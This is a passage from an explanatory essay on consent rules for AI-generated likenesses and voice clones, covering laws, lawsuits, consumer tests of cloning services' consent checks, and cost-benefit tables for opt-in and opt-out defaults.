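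New York's Fashion Workers Act, in force since June 2025, is stricter. A modelling agency needs written consent that is separate from the representation agreement and states the scope, purpose, pay and duration of the replica's use. A good clause for the illustrator would be equally narrow:

> "We may use the scan made on 4 March to show you drawing in lesson 6 of this course. We will pay you one day's fee for this. We will not use the scan in any other production or to train AI models, and we will delete it by 31 December."

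She can tell from this what she is agreeing to, and a later dispute would depend on facts that someone can check. The producer loses some flexibility but can ask her again.

### Checking consent when someone requests an image

A contract works when the company and the person deal with each other directly. Image generators handle requests from millions of strangers, and Hutiri and colleagues propose checking each request against a registry of consents. The registry is meant to cover faces and artistic styles as well as songs, although copyright generally does not protect faces or styles.

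One software agent breaks the user's request into parts. The descriptor is what the user wants to see, the transformation is how to change it, and the qualifier covers things like quality, audience and purpose. In "put this illustrator in a beach scene for my Instagram", the illustrator is the descriptor, the beach is a transformation and Instagram is a qualifier. A second agent looks up any specific person or work in the registry and compares the request with the conditions listed there. If they match, the system generates the image and records the use so that the person can see it and be paid.

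The illustrator could allow friends to put her face on birthday cards, refuse advertising and politics, and set the permission to expire after a year. Sora briefly offered something similar. A few days after launch, OpenAI let users write restrictions on how their likeness was used, such as a ban on political videos.

Hutiri and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can conflict when several people have rights in the same work, that users may disguise requests to get round the checks, and that a registry would have to operate under many countries' laws. Some artists would refuse to take part on any terms. A user's stated purpose is another weak point, since someone can make a birthday card and then post it as an advert.

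The design by Hutiri and colleagues has a more serious gap for faces. They treat consent as implicit when a user uploads something new of their own, such as a photograph or a song. That is reasonable for a user's own song, but a stranger who uploads a still of the illustrator is also supplying a photograph, and on a simple reading the system would accept it without looking her up. The most common way to make a deepfake of a private person would therefore bypass the registry.

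The company could compare every uploaded face with the registry, but that would protect only people who have registered. To recognise everyone else, it would need face scans of people who have not agreed, and Illinois and some other places require consent to collect such scans. A simpler fix is to reject uploads of realistic faces unless the user proves, with a live recording, that the face is their own or that its owner has agreed. This would block some harmless uses, such as animating a photograph of a dead grandmother.

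Permission checks before a replica is generated don't help with models that people run on their own computers, because anyone who can download the model can also remove the check. Rules on publishing replicas and taking them down therefore remain necessary.

### Parody, news and biography

Requiring permission first can suppress speech, because those with most reason to refuse are often the people others most need to criticise. A corrupt minister is unlikely to license a satirical video of himself, and a biographer who needed every subject's permission would struggle to publish anything unflattering. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reports that some senators raised First Amendment concerns about the NO FAKES bill but thought these could be resolved before a full Senate vote.

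American courts have decided case by case when using a person's likeness or performance requires permission. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act on the news. In 2018 a California appeals court rejected the actress Olivia de Havilland's claim over a television drama in which another actress played her, holding that people do not own history and cannot demand approval of how others portray them. Courts have been less tolerant of realistic copies. In 2013 a federal appeals court let a college quarterback's claim proceed against a video game that reproduced his build, shirt number and playing position, because the game showed him doing what he was known for.

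These cases suggest that a replica rule can leave people free to write about the minister, draw him or hire an actor to play him, while stopping them from making it look as though he was really there. That is a smaller loss to public debate than opponents sometimes imply, but not a trivial one, since a realistic fake can be the point of a joke.

Legislators mostly answer the objection with exceptions. The ELVIS Act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent the First Amendment protects them. Denmark's bill would allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The Danish think tank Justitia objected that "misinformation" has no clear definition in Danish law, and a member of parliament raised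 this with the minister in Kulturudvalget's *Spørgsmål 29*. Satirists who are unsure what the word covers may avoid making lawful jokes.

Stampe accepts that courts will find the boundary hard to draw. B.T. reports that someone turned one of her own photographs into a video in which she seemed to speak, and that she found it intrusive even though such a clip may be labelled as satire or posted on a satire page. A label can prevent deception, but it does not give her back control of her face. How much that loss of control should count against a joke about a minister is a political question, and the answer is different for the illustrator, who holds no public power.

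Exceptions work better in court than on a platform, because a judge can hear both sides and consider the context. A moderator with 48 hours and thousands of notices will usually find it safer to delete, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the poster no formal procedure for contesting the removal. That is reasonable for intimate images, because hardly any of them contribute to public debate. If the same short deadline applied to all replicas, politicians could use it against their critics, so a broader law should let the poster reply and penalise false notices.

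A generator that rejects every request naming a politician also blocks lawful parody. Laws against political deepfakes can be too broad as well. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive election content after the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris sued. Developers may still reasonably choose a strict filter for private individuals, since few people need to satirise them.

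### Likeness in the decision rule

The table's first row covers the stranger's request for a realistic clip of a private person. The second covers a studio that asks actors for paid replicas in scenes it has described, and the third covers a film about people who died decades ago, whose heirs hold the rights. The shares are assumptions chosen to show how the cases differ.

| Case | Would permit | Objectors who stop the use in time | Permitters who give consent | Opt-in does better if L exceeds |
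|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private person, stranger's request | 10% | 5% | 30% | 0.08G |
| Actor, described scene, paid | 60% | 5% | 90% | 0.16G |
| Long-dead figure, heirs decide | 70% | 50% | 5% | 4.4G |

L, the loss from one wrongful inclusion, is high for a private person. A fake clip can drive away her clients, and a sexual one can do lasting harm. G, the loss from one wrongful exclusion, is usually small, because someone who needs a presenter for a pen advert can generate a face that belongs to nobody. Opt-in would be the better default even if 60% of people were willing, because L would only need to exceed about 1.1G.

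Few objectors can stop a replica in time, so the first row assumes that only 5% succeed. The illustrator has to come across the clip, recognise it as a breach, find the right form and repeat this for every altered copy. A better removal process would help, but even if half of objectors succeeded in time, L would have to exceed only 0.16G.

The case for opt-in is also strong for actors, but for a different reason. The studio is already dealing with them and can easily ask, so an opt-in rule excludes few people who would have agreed. This argument depends on the studio making a specific request and the actor having a real chance to refuse.

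For people who died long ago, opt-out can be the better default. Their heirs may be numerous, unknown or uninterested, so a duty to ask would stop many films that nobody would have opposed. A well-organised estate such as King's can still object. California's 70 years of protection therefore seem long for films and documentaries, though the case for asking first is stronger when an advert makes a dead person appear to endorse a product.

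The rule is misleading for satire of powerful people. If no minister would permit it, p is zero, so under the formula opt-in causes no wrongful exclusions and permission should be required however small L is. But the formula includes only the subject's wishes and the user's loss, and the main loss falls on the audience. A legislator should therefore exempt satire, news and biography first, then use the rule to choose a default for everything else.

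## Voices: proving that the speaker agreed to be cloned

The illustrator's YouTube videos contain hours of her voice, and a few seconds of audio are enough to copy it. Speechify, a service that reads text aloud, makes a clone from a clip of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026).

The software converts the clip into a speaker representation, a list of numbers describing what stays the same in her voice whatever she says, such as its pitch and timbre. A speech generator then combines that list with any typed text to produce a recording in which she seems to say it. The generator has learned pronunciation and rhythm from many other speakers, so the clip only has to supply what distinguishes her voice from theirs. Some newer tools convert the user's voice as they talk, so a caller can hold a whole conversation in her voice.

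The illustrator might upload the clip herself to correct a sentence in a video without recording it again, but her editor or a stranger could upload an identical file. Replica laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act also cover voices, and cloning services generally tell users to get the speaker's permission, so the formal rule is often opt-in. How well that rule protects her depends on whose agreement the service records and how it checks that agreement.

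### Ways to check consent

The weakest check is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to clone the voice. The declaration may help a court later, but it doesn't stop anyone who is willing to lie.

A spoken consent phrase requires the speaker to record her own agreement. Google's cloning products ask for a recording that starts "I am the owner of this voice" and goes on to give consent, according to Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), filed by a law firm suing Google over how it trained its voice models. For the phrase to work, the software has to transcribe the recording to confirm that the words match the script, and compare the voice in the recording with the voice in the sample. Without the second check, a stranger could read the phrase himself. Even with both checks, he could clone the illustrator's voice on a service that requires only a ticked box and have that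 clone read the phrase.

A live prompt makes consent harder to fake. The service shows a random sentence and gives the speaker a few seconds to read it into a microphone, so a recording prepared in advance won't match. A fraudster then needs software that converts his voice into the victim's as he speaks. In 2025, security researchers at NCC Group found that even people with limited money and skill could get such tools, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's letters to cloning companies (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

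Identity checks, such as asking for a passport or a card payment, show who is uploading the clip. This helps the police trace a fraud, but a user can give his real name without having the speaker's permission.

Some services also keep a list of voices that nobody may clone. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, for example, has a "no-go voices" policy for certain public figures. In effect, the company refuses on their behalf by default, but the illustrator isn't on the list. Extending it to everyone would require storing a representation of everyone's voice.

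### Consumer Reports' test and what has changed since

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of six free or low-cost services with different safeguards. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice on each one from publicly available audio, as its technology policy director told a Senate subcommittee (Brookman (2025), in *Statement of Justin Brookman*). They succeeded easily on four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo), which only required users to tick a box or make a similar declaration.

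Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase before cloning a voice. Consumer Reports noted that Descript's check was easy to get round, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Although Descript checked for consent, it was one of the four services, along with Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, that asked for no more than a name or email address to open an account.

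The test shows that someone without technical skill could clone a stranger's voice on several well-known services. Because the researchers chose the six services and used one person's voice, the results don't show what share of all cloning services are lax. The year before, Proof News, an investigative outlet, had found that most of eight platforms made little or no attempt to confirm consent.

More than 75,000 people then urged the FTC to act, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*. In April 2026 Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. She asked ElevenLabs whether users must record the voice sample live, how it keeps out children's voices, and how many attempts to clone a "no-go" voice it had stopped in real time. People outside the company need that last figure to judge how well the no-go list works.

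The clearest evidence of change comes from Speechify, which the Consumer Federation of America and a group of law students retested in 2026. The service now shows users a script to read but does not check that they read it. The testers could say anything, or skip the step by uploading a file, and then tick the box. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure and had them read known scam scripts, including a call from a frightened grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail.

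The organisation sent its findings to the FTC and state attorneys general in a complaint, so it was arguing a case. Anyone with an account could repeat the test, but no one appears to have retested all six services. A consent script that the service doesn't check may be worse than no script, because it makes people think the service protects them.

### Voiceprints in Illinois

Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a person's voiceprint. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (Illinois General Assembly, 2008), which also covers fingerprints and face scans, requires companies to publish a policy for keeping and destroying the data. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

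The statute does not make every recording a voiceprint. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois user sued over audio she had recorded on Facebook and Messenger. Meta replied that it held only recordings and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston let the case proceed, reasoning that the law applies if the company could identify the speaker, whether or not it does. She declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, as Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains. On this reading, a cloning service without a written release takes a serious risk if it links a speaker representation to a named account or compares voices to check consent.

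Courts have been less clear about what counts as agreement. In September 2026 another California judge dismissed a suit over voiceprints on Meta's messaging platforms because the user had agreed to Meta's use of his data when he signed up (Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*). If other courts accept such broad terms as consent, companies could satisfy an opt-in rule with a clause that few users read.

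Amazon similarly argued that users of Voice ID, which lets its assistant Alexa recognise who is speaking, had consented during set-up. The judge let the claims continue but called the question a "close call", according to Taft's *Amazon Alexa Users' BIPA Claims Barely Survive Motion to Dismiss*. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire Episode 128* (2025) reports that a court has since certified a class of about 1.18 million Voice ID users. Damages could total about $1.18 billion at $1,000 per user, or $5.9 billion at $5,000. The Illinois statute therefore gives companies a much stronger reason to ask for consent than most privacy laws do.

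Journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators are testing in court whether Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers AI training. Seven of them sued Google, alleging that it extracted voiceprints from thousands of hours of speech to build the models behind products such as Gemini Live (Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*). Other suits name Amazon, Meta and ElevenLabs. According to Capitol News Illinois, the complaints define a voiceprint as a mathematical representation of features such as pitch and timbre. That is close to the speaker representation used in voice cloning.

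Google built a careful consent process for customers who clone a voice, but the plaintiffs say it did not ask for consent from the people whose speech trained its models. The companies can argue that training on thousands of voices does not identify any individual speaker. In August, Google and Meta asked judges to dismiss the suits (MediaPost, *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits*, 2026), and there appears to be no ruling yet. In the EU, a voiceprint that identifies someone falls under the GDPR's opt-in rule for sensitive data.

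### Automated calls

American telephone law also requires consent, but from the person being called. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received a recorded call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (FCC, 2024). Callers therefore need the recipient's prior consent unless an exemption applies. Consent for telemarketing must be in writing, and the ruling applies even if a live agent controls the voice, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024).

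If the illustrator clones her own voice and uses it to ring 500 clients about a sale, she still needs each client's consent, even though she agreed to the clone. If a stranger clones her voice and makes the same calls, the Act protects her clients but not her.

The ruling now has less force. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. A federal appeals court applied this in February 2026 and decided that oral consent is enough for telemarketing calls with a recorded or artificial voice (Womble Bond Dickinson's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Application of FCC's Prior Express Written Consent Requirement*). The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke expects defendants to argue next that a clone of a real person's voice is not "artificial". That would be a strange reading, since a computer produces every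 sound the clone makes. TCPAWorld's *AI Calls After McLaughlin* (2025) concludes that companies still need consent.

### Recordings made for one job and reused for another

In 2019 and 2020 the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage accepted small jobs on the freelance website Fiverr. Lehrman understood that his recordings were for academic research, and Sage understood that hers were test scripts for radio adverts. Their clients turned out to be Lovo employees, and the actors allege that the company used the recordings to make and sell clones of their voices (Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025)).

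In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let the actors pursue their claims for breach of contract, for deceptive business practices, and under the New York privacy law that followed Abigail Roberson's case. He dismissed the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. One copyright claim survived, according to the actors' lawyers, Pollock Cohen (2025). No later ruling appears to have been published, so the court seems to have decided only that the remaining claims can proceed.

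Suppose a voice actor in Chicago records an audio guide for a museum. The museum's contractor later passes the files to a separate speech company, which trains its generator on them and sells a synthetic voice that sounds like her.

Copyright gives her limited help. The museum may own the recordings. If she owns them, the speech company needed her permission to copy them, unless a court finds that the copying was fair use. The synthetic voice does not infringe, because copyright protects a recording and not the qualities of the voice in it. Oetken dismissed the claims about Lovo's imitations for this reason but allowed the actors to rewrite their claim about training, as Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) explains.

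Contract law gives her a good claim against the museum if their agreement covers only the audio guide. It gives her little against the speech company, which promised her nothing. Lehrman and Sage could use contract law against Lovo because its own employees had hired them.

The right of publicity applies to the speech company because it is selling a voice that listeners can recognise as hers. If the company had mixed her recordings with thousands of others and its model never reproduced her voice, she would probably have no publicity claim. The Illinois statute could still cover that case, because the company violates it when it extracts a voiceprint without a written release. She would not need to prove she lost money, but she would have to show that the training data could identify her.

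| Law | Whom she can sue | If she says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The speech company, if she owns the recordings | Training depends on fair use, and imitation is lawful |
| Contract | The museum | No other use, unless she signed a broad release |
| Right of publicity | The speech company | No commercial use of a recognisable clone |
| Illinois biometric statute | The speech company | No voiceprint, even for training |

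None of the four covers every step on its own. The cheapest protection is a sentence in the original contract that forbids AI training and voice cloning and requires the museum to bind its contractors to the same terms.

### Recordings of several people

If the illustrator uploads an interview with another artist, software can separate the two voices and clone either one. Her consent phrase covers only her own voice, so before cloning, the service should compare each voice with the one in the phrase and discard any that doesn't match.

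AI meeting assistants raise the same problem at work. Usually one person switches on the assistant, which joins a video call, transcribes it and labels who said what. This labelling may require a representation of every voice. Katelin Cruz sued Fireflies.AI in December 2025 after its assistant recorded her at a meeting of a non-profit group. She alleges that the company created and kept voiceprints without written consent or a public policy for deleting them, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI Meeting Assistants and Biometric Privacy*. The National Law Review's *Lawsuit Alleges Fireflies.AI Corp. Illegally Collects Biometric Data from Virtual Meetings* (2025) says the complaint covers every participant in a meeting.

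The host cannot agree on behalf of her guests, and guests who learn about the assistant when the call begins may find it awkward to object in front of a client or a boss. A better design would transcribe without recognising anyone, label the voices "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", and delete their voice representations when the call ends. It could label people by name if they individually agree. The host would have to fill in a few names herself.

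### When the speaker cannot read the prompt

The strictest checks fail when the speaker has died, because nobody can obtain his or her consent. The illustrator might want to use old voicemails to clone her late father's voice and have it read a bedtime story to her daughter. Amazon demonstrated something similar in 2022, when Alexa read in a dead grandmother's voice. Laws on replicas of the dead mainly concern performers and commercial use. A service could accept a declaration from the family, keep the clone private and prevent the user from exporting it. That would limit fraud, but the illustrator's brother might still find the idea unbearable. The service could at least promise to delete the clone if another close relative objects, which would make the rule opt-out within the family.

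People who have lost their speech can consent to cloning but can't say so aloud. Jennifer Wexton, then a member of the US Congress, had a neurological disease that took away most of her voice. In July 2024 she addressed the House through a clone made from her old speeches. A service that requires a live spoken prompt would turn away the people who gain most from cloning. It should let them consent in writing or through a speech device on a video call, with staff checking their identity. People who know they will lose their voice can record the consent phrase and the voice sample early.

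### Voices that only resemble someone

A company can imitate a voice without uploading any sample of it, so none of the consent checks would apply. After the singer Bette Midler turned down Ford's advertising agency, the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled for Midler, holding that it was wrongful to deliberately imitate a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A private person could not easily rely on that ruling.

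David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, is suing Google over a voice in NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge rejected Google's argument that the complaint was legally insufficient in October 2026. The ruling lets Greene try to prove his claims but does not establish that Google copied his voice.

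Requiring permission in advance suits deliberate imitation of a voice, as it does of a face, but it cannot work for accidental resemblance. If a company hires an actor who naturally sounds like a broadcaster, the actor has agreed, and the company may never have heard of the broadcaster. Requiring the broadcaster's permission would also take away the actor's right to license her own voice. The company should keep records of whose recordings it used and look into complaints. It can change the voice if many listeners mistake it for someone else's.

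### Voices in the decision rule

Few people would let a stranger clone their voice, but most people who use a cloning service probably have permission. They may be editing their own podcast, dubbing a film or narrating a book, which are among the benefits Brookman lists. It is therefore easier to count cloning attempts than people. Suppose the speaker agreed to 900 of 1,000 attempts. The other figures in this table are also assumptions.

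| Check | Unauthorised clones made | Authorised clones blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked box, with removal if the speaker complains | 95 | 0 |
| Consent phrase matched to the sample | 20 | 45 |
| Matched phrase, live prompt and identity check | 5 | 135 |

The first row is an opt-out in practice. The matched phrase prevents 75 more unauthorised clones but blocks 45 authorised ones, so it is better than the first row if L, the loss from one wrongful inclusion, is above 0.6G. Adding a live prompt and an identity check prevents 15 more unauthorised clones but blocks another 90 authorised ones, so it is worthwhile only if L is above 6G.

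For voices, L must include the losses of people the clone deceives. Victims reported losing $893 million to AI-related scams of all kinds in 2025, according to FBI figures in the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). Hassan's letters mention a New Hampshire resident who paid $5,000 after a call from criminals who had allegedly used AI to disguise their voices. If one unauthorised clone in fifty led to a $5,000 loss, the average loss would be $100 per clone. If a blocked user loses about $10 worth of time, the strictest check would then pass the test even before counting harm to the speaker.

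Criminals can move to a service with weaker checks or run a model on their own computers, so one careful company prevents fewer frauds than the table suggests. This is a reason to require every commercial service to use the matched phrase. The strictest check could then apply where misuse would do the most damage, such as real-time conversion and clones that users can export.

G averages $10 but varies widely from person to person. A podcaster whom the check blocks can record the sentence again, while someone who can no longer speak may lose her only way to sound like herself. A service that adopts the strictest check should therefore also pay staff to handle the cases that software rejects.
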